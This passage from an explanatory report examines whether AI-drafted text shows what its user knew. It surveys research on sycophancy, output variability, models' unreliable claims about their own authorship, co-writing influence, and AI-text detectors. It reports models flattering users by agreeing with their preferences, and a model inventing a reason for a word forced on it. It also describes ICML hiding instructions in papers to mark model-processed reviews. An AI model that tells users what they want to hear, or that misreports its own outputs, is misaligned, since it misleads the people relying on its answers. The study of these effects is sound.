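On those averages, a model is about one and a half times as likely to say yes after the user states a preference as after a neutral question. So if a reader has the yes but not the prompt, it is weak evidence that the user stated a preference. It is also poor support for the choice itself, since the model may only be repeating what the user wanted.

Small changes in wording affected agreement in odd ways. Asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement to 41%, while ending with "maybe?" instead raised it to 68%. The effect of "right?" also differed between model generations, raising agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowering it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol.

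*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) seems to conflict with this. It found that, in six models, sycophancy increased with how committed the user sounded. The two studies agree about plain statements, because "I've settled on Luna" is a firm commitment and drew more agreement. They differ over questions ending in "right?", where Parikh suspects that newer models are reacting to the construction and not to the user's confidence. Anyone who wants to know whether a model agreed because the user pushed it therefore needs to know the exact wording and model.

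One-word answers about cats are very different from an incident report, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) criticizes researchers for mostly measuring sycophancy without involving people. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, came closer to ordinary use. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and then asked five models for personal advice with and without that history. Another model judged whether the advice was too agreeable. Adding a memory profile, a short summary of what the chatbot had learned about the user, increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

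Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after an artificial conversation unrelated to the user, so the extra agreement can't reflect anything the user believes.

The same study asked students to rate how well two of the models had worked out their politics from the chats. Of the students, 71% rated GPT 4.1 Mini at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4. The models' explanations of political topics moved towards a student's own views only where the model had guessed those views correctly. An output can therefore reflect an opinion that the user never stated in the latest request. The clues were in the chat history, so this doesn't break the inequality, but somebody who read only the last message would miss them. A manager who has complained about careless drivers for months might give a neutral prompt and get a report that is hard on the driver, which would be evidence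 of the manager's opinion of drivers but not of the state of the brakes.

### How much outputs vary

Other parts of an output come from chance. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this by repeating prompts and counting the distinct answers. At a temperature of zero, the number of distinct answers GPT-4o mini gave to an identical prompt was about 24% of the number of runs. With slightly reworded prompts, it was 57%. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text.

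The hardware can also shift a model's probabilities slightly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several chips and batch sizes, and found that these shifts were negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and largest for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If a report could plausibly go on to discuss either the driver or the brakes, which one it discusses may depend on a single token in that range.

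But new wording doesn't always mean new content. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. Individual models kept repeating themselves, and different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long passages that matched word for word. If that is right, a phrase or idea that seems to come from the user may be one that most models would give anyone.

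*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes how far this goes, arguing that answers to the same prompt look alike partly because they share a subject. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% still passed the original study's threshold for similarity. For the main example, a request for a metaphor about time, the original study described two clusters, but the reanalysis found one dominant image and many rarer ones. Even on this more cautious reading, one answer is much more common than the rest. Worn brakes could be the stock explanation for a van that didn't stop, which rerunning the prompt would help check.

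### What rerunning a prompt could prove

Rerunning the prompt is a good test of whether the model would have written the sentence without further help from the manager. If the sentence appears in 30 of 100 fresh drafts, it need not have come from the manager. That result puts the true rate between about 22% and 40%, which is precise enough to support this conclusion.

The test is most useful when there is no transcript and the manager claims to have typed only the short prompt. If a thousand reruns never mention worn brakes, the prompt probably leads the model to mention them less than 0.3% of the time, and the claim starts to look doubtful, provided the test used the right model and settings.

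Changing the prompt can reveal more than rerunning it. The manager had typed that the driver braked but the van didn't stop in time, which hints at bad brakes. An expert could delete that clause and run the prompt another hundred times. If the sentence appeared twice instead of 30 times, the model had probably been elaborating on the driver's account. That would explain why the output mentioned worn brakes, although "we knew" would still be the model's addition.

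The two sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a match, since writing "the brakes may have been worn" doesn't amount to admitting you knew they were. They shouldn't require identical text. When *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, the model's success rate stayed close to 96%, although individual answers could differ between runs.

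Rerunning the prompt can't show what the manager knew. The inequality applies to a thousand outputs as much as to one, because they all come from the same prompt.

Experiments on models also cannot recover an output whose prompt is missing. That was the difficulty in Matter of Weber, where the expert had forgotten what he asked Copilot. ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* reports that the judge's own three queries to Copilot returned $949,070, $948,209 and $951,000. These results showed only that Copilot's arithmetic varied by about 0.3%.

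Even when the prompt is known, it may be impossible to rerun it faithfully. Parikh's study had been running for only a few months when three of its 106 models went out of service, and a lawsuit can take years. A newer version of a model is a poor substitute, as the reversal over "right?" shows. Developers can also change the instructions they add to a user's prompt without changing the product's name.

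Testers don't control all the settings either. GPT-5 doesn't let users choose a temperature, and *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some other models won't accept zero when their reasoning mode is on. But the manager's draft came from the product's ordinary settings, so those are the ones to test anyway. Holding everything else constant is harder. As Thinking Machines points out, even software that gives the same result every time on one machine may give a different one on another chip or after an update.

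Personalisation causes the most trouble. The manager's account may now hold memories of conversations about the crash and the lawsuit, and a new account has no memories. Neither is a safe stand-in for the manager's account as it was when it produced the draft, given how much memory profiles changed the advice in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. An expert would need a copy of the memory from that day, which probably only the developer could supply. Without it, reruns can still show that the model tends to mention worn brakes, but the 30% rate might be 10% or 60% for this manager.

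### Asking a model what it wrote

Investigators can also ask the model whether it wrote the sentence, but a model in a new conversation usually has no access to the old one. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this task "amnesic authorship attribution" because the model has to rely on statistical patterns in the text instead of recall.

Most models seem to be bad at recognizing their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 100 texts each at two lengths, then asked every model who had written what. Choosing from a list of all ten, the models were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. On the 500-word texts, only four models ever named themselves, and 97.7% of all guesses went to GPT or Claude models. Asked "did you write this?" about those texts, the models were right 72% of the time, while always answering no would have scored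 90%. GPT-5 ruled itself out once, reasoning that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet.

Earlier studies, reviewed in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), had reported more success, for example with models recognising their own summaries. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, offer a possible explanation for the conflict. They had five models continue answers, some written by the model itself and some by one of the other models. Every model was more certain about the next token when continuing its own text. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models and strongest in the largest. But when they asked a model outright whether somebody else had written the start of its reply, its answer relied on a separate internal mechanism. A model's calculations can therefore contain evidence of who wrote a text that is not reflected in its answer to a direct question.

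That question matters in practice because some interfaces let a user write the start of a reply and leave the model to finish it, so the user may have written some of the words in the model's half of a transcript. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that went against a model's usual preference on harmless questions, such as whether it would choose indie games or blockbusters. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing a reply that was its own. With more explicit prompting, it identified 95% of the insertions of one type.

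Results were erratic on more realistic transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on records of coding work but was close to chance on ordinary chats, and GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. Some models were more likely to claim coding work as their own if it had succeeded. Models that were only asked to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that someone had replaced an earlier reply, so a model's failure to mention an inserted confession is not evidence that the transcript is genuine.

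Asking a model what it meant is riskier still. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released by Anthropic in October 2025), Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident.

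In other trials, Lindsey added the pattern of internal activity that represents bread while the model was processing the sentence, before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the forced word didn't have a similar effect, nor did adding the pattern for an unrelated word. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text. But changing that state was enough to make it claim a word it hadn't chosen, and Lindsey calls such abilities "highly unreliable".

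Even if a model accurately reported that it had intended to write "we knew the brakes were worn", that would be a fact about the model, and the manager could still have known nothing. If an investigator instead asked the model whether the manager knew, the reply would be another output from the same prompt, with the question added. It couldn't contain more about the manager than the transcript does, and if the investigator began with "I'm sure he knew", the model would probably agree.

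## Experiments on writers and readers of AI-assisted text

When a model drafts a report for a depot manager, and the manager reads "we knew the brakes were worn" and leaves it in, how much head office can infer from that depends on how people usually treat drafts written for them by a model. Researchers have observed thousands of people writing with models and asked thousands of others what they thought of the resulting text.

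### Two results from 2023

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The other two groups saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which had hidden instructions to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other. Separate judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence.

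People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Each shift was about half a standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ). Laziness explains part of the effect, because people who finished within 160 seconds shifted most. But those who took four to six minutes shifted too, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the model's words.

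Their opinions also shifted, by about a fifth of a standard deviation with either assistant. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few people noticed the bias. Even among those who probably disagreed with their assistant, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

The other early result, on credit, comes from *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), in which 30 people each posted four postcards to a website about an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one postcard themselves, edited one that GPT-3 had drafted, picked one from three drafts and used one draft unchanged. They mostly felt that the last three belonged to the AI, but when the website asked for the author of each, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI.

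A second experiment, with 96 people, compared the AI with a fictional human ghostwriter called Sasha. The mismatch between whose text people felt it was and whom they named as author was even larger for Sasha, so it isn't peculiar to AI. Leaving the AI out also isn't clearly dishonest. One participant thought it was fine as long as the sender reviewed the text first, which treats the name as a sign that the sender approved the text rather than wrote it. Signing a postcard about a trip that never happened carries little responsibility, though, and people might be more careful about putting their names to an incident report.

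### Influence from suggestions that people reject

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on two experiments that Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues published in March 2026, with more than 2,500 participants. People wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, some of them with a deliberately biased autocomplete. Afterwards, those who had seen its suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who hadn't. This included people who had accepted none of the suggestions. So a log showing that someone typed every word of an essay wouldn't rule out the model's influence on its argument.

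For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed AI-assisted writing sessions to 19 people and interviewed them about each step, then analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. A suggestion typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. The writer then decided whether they agreed with it and built on it, instead of searching their own memory for an idea. Topics the assistant had suggested were much more likely to be in the final essay, even after the researchers allowed for text the writer had directly accepted. The interviewees still felt fully in control, because they could always edit the text.

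Usually a person supplies the gist and the model writes the sentences, as when a manager requests a report. These writers instead wrote their own sentences around a gist that came from the model. A court that asked only who chose the words would credit the writers with ideas they might not have had alone.

The researchers deliberately biased these assistants. Ordinary assistants are probably less biased, and not always in the same direction, so the size of the shifts is a poor guide to the effects of everyday use. But a suggestion that favors one side of a topic can still influence an individual user.

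Warnings didn't help much. Naaman's team tried a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, and people remained just as open to influence. A warning did better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), in which participants judged whether patterns contained more dark or light cells. The AI gave wrong advice on patterns that were 60% dark. In a second phase, which tested whether the bias had carried over, people who had used the AI without a warning misjudged 24% of those patterns, compared with 15% for those who had been warned about its errors and 6% for those who had never had its help.

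The difference probably arises because anyone can look at the cells again, but there is nothing to count when deciding about the death penalty. A warning might therefore help the manager correct the time of the crash, which is in the phone log, but do less to change a vague sense that people at the depot had been worried about the brakes.

### What the writer believed before

These results make it harder to use co-written text as evidence of belief. Suppose the manager had no particular view about the brakes on the morning of the crash, but reads the draft that afternoon, finds it plausible and comes to believe that people had known. The report then truthfully states what the manager believes when sending it, but the court wants to know what the manager knew before the van went out.

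Asking the manager may not solve this. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for participants' opinions before the task, because stating an opinion can make people stick to it. Instead they asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand. Assistants were assigned at random, so the groups should have remembered roughly the same range of earlier opinions. Their answers differed by 14% of a standard deviation. This was a smaller shift than in their current opinions, but it means that writing with the assistant had also slightly changed what people remembered thinking.

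What people said after co-writing was still fairly good evidence of what they would have said without it. Of every hundred people who wrote with the favourable assistant, 45 praised social media afterwards, and about 35 of those would have done so anyway, assuming the assistant only ever moved people towards its own side. The essays were a worse guide, since they had shifted by about half a standard deviation and the opinions by only a fifth of one, though the comparison is rough because the two measures aren't identical. So a co-written text can overstate even what its user has come to believe.

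Some disputes, like the one over Krafton's takeover, don't depend on the earlier belief. If a chatbot persuades a buyer that a clause is fair and the buyer then signs the contract, the buyer has agreed to the clause. The earlier belief matters when somebody has to prove what a person knew at the time, as with the brakes, or when a witness describes an event.

The best remedy is a record made before the person used the model. In *R v FGD*, where the complainant had rehearsed with a chatbot, the police interview served as that record. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea began with him.

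### Approving a draft that overstates

The largest of these studies did record people's opinions before AI wrote for them. In the main experiment of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. One of three models, from Anthropic, DeepSeek or OpenAI, then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the person's own paragraph. The writers had to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

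The writers edited only 23% of the AI's drafts, and mostly made small changes. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, and just over half of those times they said that it reflected their opinion better. But readers who didn't know that AI was involved rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in their views and 7.8 points more confident. Perceived confidence rose most for hesitant writers, with a gain of 18 points for somebody whose own paragraph had seemed less confident than about 90% of the others.

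The effects were weaker when the model received more input. Across 20 such scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model received only a number and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. A longer prompt therefore helps a draft represent its user but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, which assumes, debatably, that a person's unaided paragraph is the better guide to their opinion. People who write badly may undersell their views, and many of the writers thought the AI had captured their views better. But most writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. When the researchers warned a new group that this tends to happen, they edited no more and were just as likely to prefer the AI's version.

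Because the rate of editing is low, the depot manager's leaving a sentence in is weaker evidence that the manager meant it. If a draft turns "we had wondered about the brakes" into "we were concerned about the brakes", many people would let it through, and a lawyer shouldn't build a case on the difference. These figures don't show how many managers would miss an admission that the prompt never hinted at, because that is much easier to notice than a firmer tone.

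Developers can partly reduce the exaggeration. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no statistically significant difference to how extreme the writers seemed. When software chose, from several drafts, the one whose apparent stance was closest to the writer's, the exaggeration fell from 7.4 to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI's text less often, in 49% of cases instead of 59%, because the chosen drafts also sounded less clear and confident. Developers who want satisfied customers therefore have a reason to leave the exaggeration in.

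### Feeling like the author

A user who disowns a sentence may say it never felt like theirs. Whether that feeling is evidence of who composed the sentence depends on how closely feeling that a sentence is one's own correlates with having composed it.

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 302 native English speakers had up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1. Before every new prompt, they rated how confident they were that they could finish the essay alone. By the end, this confidence had fallen by at least two points out of seven for 27.5% of them. This group used more of the model's wording and ideas than people whose confidence stayed stable, and had a weaker sense of authorship. They also asked the model to edit their text directly more often. People whose confidence dipped and then recovered were more likely than this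 group to ask for feedback that they could act on themselves.

Researchers did not manipulate participants' confidence, so it's unclear whether doubt leads people to rely on the model or relying on it produces the doubt. Either way, when a user says "that essay wasn't really mine," a comparison of the texts might confirm it.

In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), Zhang, Bu and Dhillon had 176 people write an email without AI, a business proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI writing coach. On a seven-point scale, people's sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Because each kind of help came with a different task, some of that drop could be due to the tasks. For example, people may feel less attached to a business proposal than to an email.

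The test of personalisation doesn't have this flaw, because the researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to get suggestions in their own style. These participants' sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher, although their texts contained about five percentage points more AI-generated wording. A manager's sincere statement that "this sounds like something I wrote" would therefore be weak evidence that the manager wrote it.

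The ownership score also averaged several feelings, including personal connection and responsibility. Responsibility matters most for answerability, but a lower average doesn't show that people felt less responsible for the text.

In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to answer real posts from online mental health communities, using a tool that could draft or revise a reply. Interviews suggested that participants' sense of ownership depended partly on how much of the text came from the AI, but also on whether they had decided what the reply should convey and had the final say over its wording. By that standard, a manager who reads and sends the report might well feel ownership of its account of the collision, but probably not of the sentence about the brakes, because the manager was not the source of that claim.

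The most extensive personalisation was in a study of one person, *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on seven months of messages by the lead author, who has a speech impairment and types to communicate. He then used its suggestions in daily conversation for three months. The model sometimes suggested sharing intimate details of his life with the wrong people.

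Those details had come from him, but he hadn't chosen to mention them then. A personalised model can write a sentence that its user didn't ask for but that is still good evidence of what the user knows, because the model draws on the user's earlier writing. To trace such a sentence, an investigator would need the training messages as well as the prompt. Even those messages would be an imperfect record of the man, because he avoided swearing and certain jokes while the system was logging him and later removed other expressions he didn't want the model to repeat. He also helped design the system, so other people's experiences may differ.

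### What readers take from the text

Readers who don't know that a text was written with AI tend to credit the writer for its polish. Röttger and colleagues tested this by giving each of 802 readers 20 pence per round, some of which they could give to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average. They gave 2.49 pence more when AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, but only 0.58 pence more when it had changed this little.

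Seeming authentic is no better as a test. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026) compared speakers' answers on the BBC's debate programme *Question Time* with a model's imitations. Participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. A juror who thinks that paragraph three "sounds like someone admitting the truth" has no more reason to trust that impression, because it is the same kind of judgment.

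Evidence from journalism is mixed on whether disclosure corrects these impressions. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026) reviewed 47 studies, 28 of which reported how naming AI as the author affected the credibility of news. These most often found no effect, or an effect that depended on factors such as the topic. Results for trust were similar, although several of the 15 relevant studies found that trust fell.

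Labels can also mislead. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), readers in the US and UK were more sceptical of headlines with that label, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them, because they assumed AI had done all the work. A label that shows only that AI was involved doesn't identify which sentences to doubt, so on the incident report it might lead head office to doubt the collision as well as the brakes, although the manager had supplied the facts of the collision.

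News is also a poor model for apologies and other personal messages, where readers care about the writer's effort as well as accuracy. One postcard writer in the study by Draxler and colleagues expected people to be offended "if they thought I couldn't be bothered" to write. Fear of causing offense gives people a reason to hide their use of AI in the messages where readers most want to know about it.

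Some of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed also worried about messages written without AI. They expected that if the tool became common, readers would start doubting every reply, an effect the researchers call "authorship spillover". Only a handful of interviewees predicted this, and the study didn't test it on readers. If they are right, someone who writes a condolence letter without AI may get less credit for it because others could have used a chatbot.

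### Credit and blame in four countries

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in 2023 that people who use AI deserve less credit for good text but no less blame for bad text. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public agrees. They told 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore about Robin, who quickly skimmed a blog post and published it. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Robin had written it without AI, generated it with a standard model, or generated it with a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

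| Country | Credit: standard model compared with no AI | Credit: personalised model compared with standard | Blame: standard model compared with no AI | Blame: personalised model compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | −18.5 | +14.3 | +11.4 | +1.8 (not significant) |
| US | −24.7 | +17.6 | +5.5 (not significant) | −2.7 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | +5.1 (not significant) | −3.1 (not significant) | +5.3 (borderline) |
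| Singapore | no data | +17.6 | no data | +3.7 (not significant) |

Participants gave Robin less credit when Robin used a standard model in all three countries with data. Blame did not fall significantly in any of them, and in the UK it rose. These results support the argument well as a description of what people think. Participants also gave Robin more blame than credit when no AI was involved, but credit and blame may not be comparable on a single scale, so the changes within each column are better evidence than the gap between the two.

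Robin skimmed the post in every version, so Robin falls somewhere between the manager who reads the report and the one who doesn't. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." People can hold Robin responsible without thinking that Robin believed the disinformation or meant to deceive anyone.

Robin got about as much credit for a post written with the personalised model as for one written without AI, even though using the personalised model took no more effort than using the standard one. Some participants explained that the model had drawn on Robin's own earlier work. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that style personalisation made writers feel more ownership of their texts. The results give little reason to expect that jurors would also be quicker to blame people for what their personalised models write. The only significant increase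 in blame was in China, and it disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences such as participants' experience with AI.

### From low stakes to confessions, contracts and testimony

Participants in these experiments had little at stake in what they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for about six minutes' work, and an essay about social media was not going to lead to a lawsuit. Park and colleagues offered to double the pay for the best tenth of the essays, but a well-written essay could earn that bonus even if it contained an invented admission.

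Because participants were randomly assigned the suggestions they saw, it is safe to conclude that the suggestions caused the shift in opinion. Such tasks are much less reliable for predicting how often this happens when a job or a prison sentence is at stake. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that writers may check and edit more in such situations. But people at work are also often tired and short of time, and in the social media experiment, those who hurried were affected most. It's hard to say in advance whether the higher stakes or the fatigue and haste would matter more for a manager writing up a crash at the end of a shift.

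For contracts, the low rate of editing is more worrying than the shifts in opinion. Someone who doesn't notice that a draft makes their political views sound firmer might also miss a change from "we aim to deliver by Friday" to "we will deliver by Friday". But parties to a contract usually have more reason to read it than survey participants have to read a paragraph.

Testimony is closer to the experiments in one way, since a witness may sincerely repeat an idea that came from a chatbot. But the experiments on opinions didn't test memory for events, and changing somebody's opinion of social media is different from changing their memory of a car accident. Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions within minutes of the writing task, whereas witnesses often testify months or years later. The shift might have faded by then, or the witness might have strengthened it by rereading their statement.

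Confessions are the furthest from what researchers have tested. People normally know whether they smashed a car, so an AI suggestion would sway them less easily than it would on a political opinion. Suggestions are a greater risk when an admission concerns something vague, such as what "we" knew at a depot with several staff.

In a better experiment for that case, researchers would tell a random half of the participants that a cart's brakes were worn, then have everyone use the cart for a small delivery task in which it fails. Each participant would then get a model's draft of an incident report containing "we knew the brakes were worn", with a bonus for accuracy and a penalty for admitting fault. Comparing the share of each group that kept the sentence would show how strongly keeping it indicates knowledge.

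## Detectors, drafting records and disclosure rules

An editor, a teacher or a head office usually has to judge a finished text without seeing a transcript of any exchange with an AI. They can run the text through detection software, ask for a record of how the writer produced it, or require writers to disclose any use of AI.

### How detectors work

The simplest AI-text detectors measure predictability. Language models tend to pick likely words, so a text made up almost entirely of likely words looks AI-written. Some detectors refine this by comparing the probabilities that two different models give the same text. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of labelled human and AI writing, and they use whatever differences they find between the two.

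Much of the recent research tests Pangram, a commercial classifier. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference that used Pangram to screen papers, explains that the classifier divides a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each one contains AI-generated text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and the document's score is the share of windows flagged. A document can therefore score 100% even if a model did not write every word. The depot manager's one-page incident report might fit into a single window, in which case the sentences about the gate and the brakes would get the same result.

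General-purpose models can now detect AI-generated text too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a document and a short prompt asking who wrote its prose and who had its ideas. In a collection of 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-generated ones, the same share as Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none as AI-generated and Gemini flagged one.

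Asking these models to explain their verdicts improved their accuracy overall, but some of the explanations were bad. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date before 2022. When it used that argument about AI-written texts with human ideas, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

### Recognising a writer or a model by style

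Stylometry identifies writers by habits of style, such as punctuation, sentence length and the frequency of common words like "but" and "however". An investigator normally compares the disputed text with samples from each candidate. Desai and colleagues found that the strongest models can often identify a writer without being given samples, because they learned many people's styles in training. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public.

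This works only for people who have published a lot. Opus 5.5 was tested on 91 stories by unfamiliar writers and identified none of the writers, so it would not help identify a depot manager. Head office could compare the incident report with the manager's old emails, but a match would prove little if the manager used a model that imitates its user's style.

Models can also recognise one another's writing. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It did much worse with texts by models from eight other developers, and the models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. An investigator who knows the company could at least ask it for the transcript.

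### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the developer's software adds as the model chooses words. In a method Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists before each choice, then makes green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count the green tokens and compare the total with the number expected by chance.

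If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a person who writes 200 tokens should use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than one time in ten million. Short passages don't contain enough evidence. "We knew the brakes were worn" is about seven tokens long, and all seven would be green by chance one time in 128.

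The false-alarm rate of a watermark detector depends on its statistical test and hardly at all on the writer's style, which is an advantage over other detectors. But watermarks can identify only text from developers who add them, as Google does in its Gemini chatbot. Rewriting the text weakens the watermark, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave it out.

Library Learning Space (2026) reports that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) put hidden instructions in the papers it sent out for review, so that a model given the paper would add telltale signs to its output. ICML then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had broken its AI rules when reviewing other people's work. Such a sign is strong evidence that a model processed the paper, but weaker evidence of what the reviewer asked the model to do. This distinction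 matters because one of the two options in ICML's *LLM Policy* lets reviewers use a model to polish a review but not to write it.

### Accuracy on mixed text

Detectors now distinguish fully human text from fully AI-generated text very well. Co-written text is harder to classify, partly because its words and ideas can come from different sources.

*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that judges whether a document's ideas came from a person or an AI. The software reduces the document to an outline of its claims and events, and a classifier judges the outline without seeing the original wording. The paper compares the detector with Pangram 4 on two kinds of mixed text: documents that models wrote from full outlines of human texts, and 50 stories that 17 computer scientists wrote by hand from outlines of AI-generated stories.

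| Text | Flagged by Pangram 4 | Flagged by IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|
| AI prose from a detailed human plan | 92% | 7% |
| Human prose from an AI plan | 8% | 68% |

Neither detector is simply wrong here, because Pangram detects who composed the words and IdeaLens detects who decided what to say. IdeaLens is less well tested, with a sample of only 50 stories, and its makers acknowledge that it doesn't cleanly handle documents whose ideas came from both a person and a model. The incident report is such a document, and a single verdict on the whole page can't separate the manager's facts from the model's additions.

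Studies disagree about how often detectors flag lightly edited text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that after a model lightly edited abstracts, the detector Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of them and another detector, GPTZero, flagged 38 to 49%. NeurIPS had GPT-5.5 edit 100-word passages from ten papers that predate ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of the passages after proofreading or copy-editing, and none in which the model had written only the last fifth. But ten passages is a very small sample. If Pangram generally flagged a quarter of copy-edited passages, it would still flag none in a test of ten about 6% of the time.

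The studies may also count different things as AI writing. Some of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count a human text as AI prose after any edit by a model, even one that changed only 2% of the words. Pangram's makers instead count an edited text as human if the amount of editing is below a threshold.

Results also depend on which model wrote the text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. The detector Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. The rewrites were probably harder to catch than fully generated text because they were short and kept a person's findings. Pangram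 retired this version in September 2026, so the exact figures may be out of date.

The researchers' own detectors had the same weakness. A detector trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4%. Running a separate detector for each of the 23 models caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged about one in eight human abstracts.

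*C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, scores detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One classifier scored 0.741 on text that a model had generated from a brief prompt, but only 0.545 when a model had filled a few scattered gaps in a human text.

### False alarms for non-native writers

People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes the best-known test of whether this misleads detectors. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI edits.

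Many of those detectors are now obsolete, but free ones still vary widely in how often they flag human writing as AI-generated. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged almost none, MAGE flagged 16.7%, and four simple predictability measures flagged nearly all. The highest figures aren't good evidence of bias against non-native writers in particular, because a detector that flags everything mainly has a badly chosen threshold, and the study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison.

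After professional editing, MAGE's false alarm rate on the manuscripts fell to 7.6%, while that of another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. Each manuscript's author and content stayed the same, so the detectors were reacting to style.

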